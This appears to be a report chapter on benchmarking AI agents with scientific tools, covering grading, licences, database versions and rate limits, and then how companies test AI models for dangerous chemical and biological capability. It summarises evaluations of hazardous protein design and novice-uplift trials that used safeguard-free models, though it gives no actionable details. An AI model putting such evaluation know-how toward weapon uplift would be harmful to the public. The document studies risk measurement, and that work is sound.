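Experts can recognise a valid approach that nobody expected, but they are expensive. At one minute per criterion, a scientist would need about 317 hours to mark one model's answers to all of LifeSciBench, and more than 6,000 hours to mark answers from ten models, each tested with and without tools. A language model judge can do the same work far faster and at much lower cost, so tests of this size rely on one.

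Marking is best divided between a program, a judge and experts. The program can check numbers, structures and DNA sequences, and the judge can mark explanations using a detailed rubric and access to the agent's files. Experts can mark a sample of the same answers to estimate *m* and *r*. The sample should include many answers that are likely to be wrong, since eight failures among 221 items were far too few to measure how many failures the judge missed. It should also include answers from both conditions, because a judge that is accurate on an agent's reports may still be too generous to a model writing from memory.

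## Licences, versions and rate limits

Even with a perfect grader, two laboratories can get different scores for the same model on the same questions. One may lack a licence for a program that the other uses, or they may have different releases of a database. One may also send a public service so many requests that it stops responding.

### Who may run the program

Anyone can download and run PHREEQC or LAMMPS, but the DFT code VASP needs a paid licence. Under VASP Software GmbH's *Software License Agreement for the Use of VASP*, an academic group pays €5,000 and names up to six users, who must all work in the same unit at the same location. The group needs written consent to give anyone else access, including collaborators elsewhere.

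The VASP licence requires a group that uses the software for benchmarking to keep the numbers confidential unless the company permits publication in writing. The company probably had tests of computing speed in mind, but the wording doesn't exclude tests of AI agents, so an evaluator would be wise to ask before publishing.

An agent creates a further problem because its harness sends whatever the agent reads to the model's provider. VASP Software GmbH's *Guidelines on the Use of AI Tools in Connection with VASP Software* treat that provider as a third party. They let AI tools write scripts and interpret VASP's output, but forbid sending the source code or the pseudopotential files to a public service that may train on them. A laboratory could therefore use some models with VASP but not others, depending on each provider's terms. The guidelines also forbid giving an AI tool the login for the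 VASP repository, so an agent can't fetch VASP the way coding agents in CompBioBench could fetch open-source tools.

Other codes have similar terms. MS1P's *Academic License Agreement* (2025) for FHI-aims, another program for calculating how electrons behave in materials, prohibits use by or on behalf of third parties. A university that ran FHI-aims for an AI company's test would probably break this agreement. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) lets its users run Gaussian 16, a quantum chemistry program, only for academic work. TACC's *GAUSSIAN Usage Agreement* also prohibits users from helping Gaussian's competitors.

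Even a shared example may be incomplete. The University of New Mexico's computing centre offers a sample VASP calculation on table salt, but licensed users must add the pseudopotentials for sodium and chlorine themselves (UNM CARC, *POTCAR file*).

### Marking VASP inputs without VASP

CompMat-Bench, the materials science test, mostly avoids this problem. VASP appears in 28 of its 94 single tasks, but the agent never has to run it. The agent writes input files in 16 of these tasks, and in the other 12 it analyses output that Zhang and colleagues had already computed.

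To mark an input file, the grader works out which value VASP would use for each important setting, including any the agent left out. For example, two tasks need `LASPH = .TRUE.`, which corrects for electron density that isn't spherical around an atom. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash omitted it in both tasks and failed, because VASP's default is `.FALSE.`. Running VASP might not have exposed this mistake, because the program accepts either value.

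The grader can't show that a calculation would converge, though. Agents had no access to Quantum ESPRESSO on single tasks either, even though it is free, so the main reason for this design was computing time rather than licences. A laboratory without a VASP licence can repeat all the single tasks, but at least two of the eight workflows include steps that correspond to VASP tasks.

### Commercial programs on a screen

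Because a test of graphical software has to run the software, the *OSWorld-Science* team obtained licences in advance for closed-source programs such as SAS and promised not to train agents on the recorded runs. The team does not plan to publish all of the recordings, because some of the software requires a licence. The released recordings cover 128 of the 146 tasks.

Leaving out tasks for lack of a licence can change a score a lot. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 22.6% on the whole test but about 88% on the 20 statistics tasks, which use SAS and R. If a laboratory without SAS dropped all 20, Luna's average would fall to about 12%:

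(146 × 22.6 − 20 × 88) / 126 ≈ 12.2

Models that are weaker at statistics would lose less, so the ranking could change too.

### When the right answer changes

The gene TP53 has different positions in GRCh37 and GRCh38, the human reference genomes released in 2009 and 2013. If a benchmark took its answer from GRCh37 without naming that release, an agent that correctly read the position in GRCh38 would be marked wrong.

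Updates to a simulator's data can have the same effect. PHREEQC reads its chemical constants from a database file, including a constant *K* that measures how readily each mineral dissolves. If we ignore how the ions affect each other, the dissolved concentration of a mineral that splits into two ions is √*K*. If log<sub>10</sub> *K* is −8.00, the concentration is 0.1000 millimoles per litre. If a new release changes log<sub>10</sub> *K* to −7.99, the concentration becomes 0.1012. The options in PHREEQC-MCQ-200 are so close together that this revision could make a different one correct.

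Zhang, Qomi and colleagues therefore used a single version of PHREEQC, 3.8.6, with their own checked copy of the database file, and fixed both in their release. Zhang and colleagues list the version of nearly every simulation code and Python package used in CompMat-Bench, and give every agent the same offline manuals. Dip and colleagues, who tested agents on faulty databases, also prevented runs from starting if their own code differed from the frozen version.

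Other laboratories can't always get the version of a licensed program that a paper lists. According to VASP Software GmbH's *FAQs*, a licence covers the release a group bought and minor upgrades for three years. Zhang and colleagues used VASP versions 6.1.0 and 6.4.1, and a group with a valid licence may have neither.

### What a stored copy leaves out

Like a fixed collection of papers, a stored copy of a database goes out of date. A model trained after the copy was made may give a newer value and lose a mark for it. The copy also removes part of the work, because an agent that reads a local file never has to handle an outage, a changed web address or a list split over several pages.

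Offline documentation has a similar drawback. In the CompMat-Bench task where the LAMMPS manual misled the agents, an agent with web access might have found a forum post or a working script with the right form. Blocking the web kept the test repeatable but removed a source that most LAMMPS users would have checked.

Some files are also too big to share easily. The intermediate files behind CompMat-Bench take up about a terabyte, and Zhang and colleagues did not release them. Outsiders can rerun the grader, but they would have to repeat many of the simulations to check how the team got its reference values.

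### How parallel agents exceed a limit

Public databases limit how fast each user can send requests. NCBI's *New API Keys for the E-utilities* (2017) announced that computers sending more than three requests a second would get an error message. With a key, a code that identifies the user, NCBI now allows ten a second by default and more on request. PubChem's *Programmatic Access* asks users to send no more than five requests a second.

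Rate limits can change while a benchmark stays the same. According to NLM, the library that runs NCBI, two more of its services got a default limit of three requests a second in July 2021. A harness that queried them faster could have started failing that month, even though the model and the questions had not changed.

If 20 agents on one computer each send a request every two seconds, together they send ten requests a second. Without an API key, NCBI accepts three of these and refuses seven. If the refusals are random and the agents don't retry, a task that needs five replies has a 0.3<sup>5</sup> chance of getting them all, or about 0.2%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of agents.

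| Agents at once | Requests per second | Tasks with all five replies, no key | Tasks with all five replies, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 7.8% | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 40 | 20 | under 0.01% | 3.1% |

A tester who ran 20 agents at once without an API key might conclude from the rate-limit errors that the model can't use NCBI, but would see none of these errors when running one agent at a time.

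The 100% figures are optimistic because they assume evenly spaced requests. If five agents send requests at random moments, averaging a combined 2.5 a second, more than three requests will arrive in about a quarter of all seconds. NCBI would refuse about 17% of all requests, and only about 40% of tasks would get all five replies at the first attempt.

Retrying failed requests helps, but it can use up the agent's steps. If 70% of requests fail, an agent needs about 17 calls on average to get five replies, which is most of a 24-step allowance like the one in the PHREEQC test. It is better for the harness to queue all the agents' requests together and send three a second. At that rate, the 1,000 requests needed for 200 such tasks would take less than six minutes.

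Agents that share a key also share its rate limit. The developer's note *Things may be slower than usual* (2019) points out that two or three people using one key at the same time could exceed its limit and lock everyone else out.

### Refusals and partial answers

When NCBI refuses a request, it returns an error such as "API rate limit exceeded", which the agent or harness can recognise before waiting and trying again. But when Dip and colleagues asked 14 research databases for more records per page than they allow, six returned fewer than requested, with no error. Waiting doesn't help in these cases. The agent has to notice that records are missing and request the remaining pages.

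If a badly written script looks up the gene for each of 500,000 genetic variants and NCBI refuses some of the requests, the script may leave those rows blank and carry on. The table looks complete unless someone checks for blanks, and an agent that reads only the first few rows will probably miss them.

Testers should also treat refused requests and partial answers differently in the results. They can fairly rerun a task if the service refused a request because of their own parallel runs. Partial answers are part of how the real service behaves, so an agent that fails to check for them has made a mistake that a scientist would care about.

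### Variation with fixed tools

Scores also vary when the tools stay the same. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues ran five models four times each on the PHREEQC questions, with the same program, database and outline version of the report. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column gives the standard deviation of the three reruns in percentage points.

| Model | First run | Reruns | Standard deviation |
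|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0 | 84.5, 84.5, 83.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0 | 56.0, 55.0, 54.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5 | 86.0, 84.0, 84.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 68.0, 71.5, 73.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0 | 49.0, 55.5, 48.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.1's score dropped 7.5 points between its second and third reruns. If someone had updated the database between those reruns, the update would have looked harmful.

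The true variation may be larger, because the team patched the results for the questions with the longest reports in every rerun, which seems to have kept those answers the same. On the 163 questions with shorter reports, GPT-5.1's standard deviation was 5.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated 20 CompMat-Bench tasks five times with each of three models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93 of its 100 attempts and had mixed results on only two tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 88 and had mixed results on three. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 62 and had mixed results on 11, so a single run is a much less reliable measure of DeepSeek's performance on any one task.

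Changes in a live service add to this variation. Testers can separate the two by sending the service the same set of queries before and after each run, with no model involved. If the replies differ, the service has changed.

### Simulated services

StableToolBench, from 2024, was an early attempt to keep changes in online tools from affecting test results. It put a server between the agents and the live web services of an older benchmark. The server returned stored replies where it had them and could use GPT-4 to write plausible ones for services that no longer worked. The generated replies are good enough to test whether an agent calls a tool correctly, but a chemistry test also needs the values in them, such as melting points, to be correct.

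Dip and colleagues avoided invented replies by building their own small services. Their agents work from a command line and query eight local services, which the harness resets before each task. The data are fixed, so a program can calculate the correct count. The services have no outside limit on requests, and the researchers can introduce one fault at a time. The same method could test how agents handle refusals if the server rejected a set share of requests.

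Real databases are far larger and less tidy, however, so Dip and colleagues also tested agents on some of those. A local service is better for finding out why an agent fails, and a live one is better for testing whether the agent can handle the database scientists actually use.

### What to record

Another laboratory can interpret a tool score much more easily if the testers record:

- the version of every program, database file and manual
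- the date of each stored copy, or the dates of the runs if the source was live
- the licence needed for each program, and any tasks or run records left out because of it
- each service's request limit, how many agents ran at once and whether they shared a key or internet address
- how often the harness retried a failed call, how long it waited and whether retries counted as steps
- every refused, failed or incomplete call, with its error message and the task it affected

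## Tool-free questions as tests of dangerous chemistry and biology capability

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Many of these tests consist of questions that the model answers without tools. A company may release a model with too little protection if the score understates what it can do with scientific software, or block help that ordinary biologists need if the score overstates the danger.

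### The question sets companies use

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. As far as they could tell, four of the eight had published nothing about such testing. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common question sets were three public ones.

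The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a 2024 benchmark, has multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 in biology and 408 in chemistry. Its developers designed it to help researchers make models forget such knowledge. Ho and Berg think many of its questions read like a science quiz.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, often accompanied by an image. Its writers aimed for questions whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

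Companies also use four parts of LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2. ProtocolQA contains questions about errors in laboratory protocols, SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios about DNA and protein sequences, and FigQA about figures. FutureHouse wrote these to test research assistants, not to measure dangerous capability. Human experts scored about 79% on SeqQA in the comparison with the biomedical agent Biomni.

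In early 2023, models mostly scored below experts on public biology question sets. By June 2025 they had clearly passed the experts on most of them, and Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated. On the VCT, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists in early 2025. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57.4% on the VCT and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Mythos Preview's score was more than twice the experts' score, but it still missed over 40% of the questions.

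### What a low score can rule out

Tool-free questions can help rule out dangerous capabilities. If a harmful task requires certain knowledge and a model lacks it, the model can't help with that part of the task. But a model that has the knowledge doesn't necessarily enable a user to complete the task, because the user may lack something else it requires.

A low score is reassuring only if a dangerous model would rarely get one. Suppose that testers initially give a model a probability *h* of being able to provide serious help. Let *s* be the share of capable models that score high, and *f* the share of incapable models that also score high. After a low score, the probability that the model is capable is

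P(capable | low) = *h*(1 − *s*) / (*h*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*))

With invented values of 20% for *h*, 95% for *s* and 30% for *f*, a low score reduces the probability from 20% to about 1.8%. A high score raises it from 20% to about 44%, which justifies further testing but is far from proof of danger.

Tools weaken this argument because they can supply what the model lacks. GPT-4o could convert chemical names into structures only with ChemToolAgent's tools, so it would have been wrong to rule out this ability from its no-tool score. Literature search and sequence software have similar effects on parts of LAB-Bench. A capable system is therefore more likely to get a low no-tool score, which lowers *s* in the formula. If *s* falls to 60%, a system with a low score has a 12.5% probability of being capable, about seven times as high as before.

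A near-perfect score is weak evidence of capability when almost every model gets one. If every capable model and 98% of incapable ones score high, a high score raises the probability that a model is capable only from 20% to 20.3%. A low score would still be informative, but hardly any new model gets one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says companies could until recently use below-expert scores to help rule out risks, but these tests are no longer enough because models now beat experts on most of them.

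### Epoch AI's critique

Ho and Berg reach a similar conclusion. They regard poor results as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but find good results highly ambiguous. They trust the VCT most, because it deliberately tests practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. They are more doubtful about ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published protocols. It's unclear how closely the inserted errors resemble real mistakes, and a person with bad intentions could read the correct published version instead.

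Many of the companies' other tests are hard to judge because so little about them is public. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial to measure uplift, or how much better people do with an AI system than without it. The group with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one of its danger thresholds at five times that baseline, which would be a score of 125%. The scale may go above 100%, but Anthropic did not publish its range. Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, but publishing the range of a score doesn't seem dangerous.

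The review also considers two objections from people who doubt that language models add much risk. They argue that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which people learn by practice and cannot easily put into words, and that it requires well-equipped laboratories. The question sets do not test manual skill or access to laboratories. Ho and Berg do not think either objection settles the matter, since many people already have access to laboratories and virologists do not seem to consider manual skill clearly more important than other obstacles. They conclude that Anthropic was largely justified in giving Claude Opus 4 stricter protections, because the company's tests could not rule out the danger.

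### Novices with language models

Even on tasks done entirely on a computer, a model's own score may differ from what a user gets out of it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, with either language models or only the internet. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had been tested on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best answers the models could give.

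The largest test in a real laboratory is a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks modelled on work with viruses. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The staff assessing the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

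Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with them succeeded and 55.3% of those without. If the models had no effect, a difference at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was somewhat wider and statistically significant.

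Too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to show that language models make no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a mild hindrance to a substantial benefit. People with models also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

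The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction). Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12% for work without models and 27% for work with them.

One explanation is that text is a poor way to teach manual work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, but people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

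A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a DNA task in which participants had to choose materials on the computer before starting the laboratory work. The original study had counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing the right materials, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 had both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

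This raises the apparent success rate of the hands-on work from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%). The 29 may have been more capable or careful than the rest, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. The figures show that part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was failure at a computational step, and the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined no longer make several of the mistakes. The figures cover only the group with language models and do not by themselves show how much uplift better models would have given. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result to estimate the effect of models with added tools, and mention Biomni Lab as a newer system that makes fewer errors in sequence analysis.

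Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller trial earlier, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They gave Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had no laboratory experience a routine task with bacteria, and compared those who had an AI reasoning model with those who had only the internet. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier hands-on studies were short, had ten participants at most, or both. Such a pilot can show how to run a trial, but it can't measure uplift with any precision.

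Some biosecurity researchers think that a lack of laboratory experience offers less protection than the first results suggested. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that security professionals risk relying too much on this barrier. Their argument draws on the experience of SecureBio's scientists, whereas the trial measured what novices did. But the trial lasted eight weeks, and a determined person could practise for longer.

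### Tests that give agents biological tools

Four studies test agents that can use biological software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the research organisation RAND. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests DNA design and laboratory automation. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tests protein design, and *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can choose changes to a protein that would make it more hazardous.

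| Test | Models | Scores without tools | Laboratory evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's study | 7 | No | None |
| ABC-Bench (June) | 8 | No | Three harmless robot experiments |
| ABLE (September) | 15 | No | None |
| DRYLAB-Bench (October) | 15 | Yes | Existing measurements |

RAND's study tested choosing a tool separately from operating it. All seven models could name suitable tools for a given function, and many scored at or near 80%. They did worse when the question described a realistic project without stating which function it needed. Most agents could sometimes operate two protein tools on simple tasks, but few succeeded every time, and many failures came from mishandled data. Adding biological detail to the prompt did not reliably help. The study shows that agents can begin to use specialist tools, but it does not show that the resulting designs would work.

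ABC-Bench has three tasks. The first two are to design short pieces of DNA that join into a longer one and to write a program that makes a liquid-handling robot join them. Every tested agent beat the median human expert on both. The experts averaged 0.33 out of 1 on the DNA design and 0.20 on the robot program, while the best models scored perfectly on each. Models did worst on the third task, which concerns a safeguard.

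These expert scores are low partly because the tasks also test programming. The experts had relevant biology experience and at least two years of Python, but at most five hours per task and no AI help. Some reasoned correctly about the biology and then made a mistake in the code. A biologist working with a programmer would probably have done better, so the comparison does not show that the agents know more biology.

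Liu and colleagues also ran three harmless experiments with a standard laboratory kit and a robot controlled by programs from o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. All three produced the right DNA. A person set up the equipment, as in many of the laboratory demonstrations described earlier. That person also told the model where everything was and passed on any error messages, and the model usually fixed each error on the first attempt. The model had done worse in simulation, where it didn't always check its own programs.

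ABLE divides a protein design project into a planning task and eight other tasks, and gives each agent ten attempts at each task. Eleven experts tried three of the nine tasks. They averaged 0.55 on planning, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0.88. The experts scored 0.86 on running a design program, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and more than Gemini 3 Pro.

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps. That is much easier than completing the project, because every step starts from correct inputs even if the agent failed the step before. Multiplying the model's success rates, as Cai and colleagues suggest, gives an estimate for the whole sequence. It succeeded every time on four of the steps, so only the other four lower the result:

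0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7%

A user who could recognise a failed step and repeat it would do much better than this, but a novice might not notice the failure. The benchmark also scores new proteins mainly with prediction software. Nobody made the proteins, so a design could score well because of an error in the software and still fail in reality.

An average score can also understate what a model can do. Two models in ABLE, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, often announced a plan and then stopped without calling any tool. On the step that runs the design program, Kimi K2 averaged 0.48 over all attempts but 0.96 when Cai and colleagues excluded those that stopped early. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 0.29 and 0.97. Someone using these models could tell them to continue. A fair test of an ordinary product may count such failures in full, but a test of dangerous capability should also report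 the higher figure.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Seven of the 15 models tested in ABLE, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, declined every task. This shows that their safeguards responded, but it doesn't measure what the models could do without those safeguards.

### The one comparison without tools

DRYLAB-Bench has 30 tasks, each with a protein and a harmful goal. The agent suggests small changes to the protein, and the grader usually looks up the effect of each change as measured in earlier laboratory experiments. The benchmark can therefore test agents against real measurements without anyone making anything dangerous. The score is how much riskier the agent's choices are than the average change, measured in standard deviations.

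The 15 models averaged 0.359 without tools and 0.475 with prediction tools and up to four rounds of revision. If the measurements followed a bell curve, this gain would move a typical choice from about the 64th percentile to the 68th. The share of choices in the riskiest tenth rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, compared with 10% for random choices. On average, the models therefore showed most of the measured ability without tools.

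The gain may come from the agents' extra chances to revise their choices rather than from the tools. Wang and colleagues tried giving models extra rounds without tools, but the results were too noisy to use. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting where the developer allowed one. The reasoning setting made a very large difference on the genetics problems in GeneBench-Pro, so both scores might rise with longer reasoning.

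The average also combines very different results. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 0.19, Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing, and two models scored slightly lower with tools. Claude Fable 5 had the largest gain, 0.47, but it refused in 87 of its 90 attempts, so that figure is based on very few answers. Some tools measured a different property from the one the task required, and some models still relied on the misleading results.

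Wang and colleagues found that models with lower no-tool scores tended to gain more from tools. This fits the chemistry and sequence tests in which tools narrowed the gap between models. But some of this pattern would appear even if tools had no effect, because a model whose no-tool score is low by bad luck will tend to score higher when tested again.

The paper describes its results as showing a severe threat, which is a stronger claim than its data support. Each measurement covers one property of one protein in a controlled experiment, usually not the protein's effect in a whole organism. The agent also did not have to produce anything. About 16% of the final choices had no measurement, so the grader used a software estimate.

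### Chemistry tests

All four of these studies concern biology. WMDP's 408 chemistry questions test recall without tools, and a low score on them could be especially misleading because a chemistry toolkit can add so much. Testers can measure how much it adds by giving a model the same tasks on harmless molecules with and without the toolkit, as Yu and colleagues did. This would show whether the tools make up for something the model can't do alone, but not whether a person could obtain the materials or make the molecule safely.

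### What recent system cards decide

Companies have started to include tools in these tests. Liu and colleagues note that 2025 model cards from Anthropic and OpenAI refer to ABC-Bench's tasks, in which agents can run code and, in some cases, search the web. Meta's Code World Model report, described earlier, compared scores with and without a literature search agent. This comparison shows how much a no-tool score would have understated the system's capability.

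Anthropic's 2026 virology trial also tested a model as an agent. The control group scored 0.27 on average, and Mythos Preview working as an agent averaged 0.68 (*Section 2*). The gap reflects both the model's knowledge and its ability to act, so it can't be attributed to tools alone.

Anthropic no longer tries to rule out the lower of its two levels of chemical and biological risk for its leading models. In September 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reaches the same verdict and says that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher level.

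According to an outside review by MCNAIR, Anthropic's assessment now focuses on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, which is harder to test. Multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to testing this because much of an expert's value lies in choosing an approach and noticing when results look wrong. Agents still often fail at both in ordinary research tasks. The trials with novices do not measure this either, because experts can recognise bad advice and already have the manual skills.

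### Cheap questions as a first screen

The main advantage of a question set is that testers can rerun it on every new model within days. Active Site's trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, during which companies released four new leading models. A team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year.

Developing a question set can cost more than running a trial, which weakens the cost argument for questions. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a METR post by one of the people who ran it. The same post estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million to develop and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Reuse makes a question set cheaper per run, but models have beaten the experts on most of these sets within months, and rerunning a set after that does little to rule out dangerous capability.

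METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check how well the cheaper tests reflect actual risk. If a new model scored much higher on the questions but gave novices no more help, testers would learn that the question scores overstated its danger. Trials could also be used to check tests with tools. One group could use an ordinary chatbot and another an agent with biological software, which would directly measure how the tools affect people's performance.

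Questions probably work best as a first screen when the model answers them both with and without tools. A model that fails without tools and also fails with good ones is much less likely to be able to help with dangerous work than a model that failed without tools and was not tested with them. The test with tools needs several attempts at each task, a version of the model that does not refuse, and a harness that lets the model recover from errors. Otherwise a low score may only reflect a poor harness or effective safeguards.

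The limits of tool-free tests matter most for models whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs its own model can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, and METR limits its proposal to releases that can be reversed in this way. A developer cannot recall published weights, and other people can connect the model to new tools for years afterwards. A reassuring score without tools therefore describes only the least capable system that anyone is likely to build with such a model.
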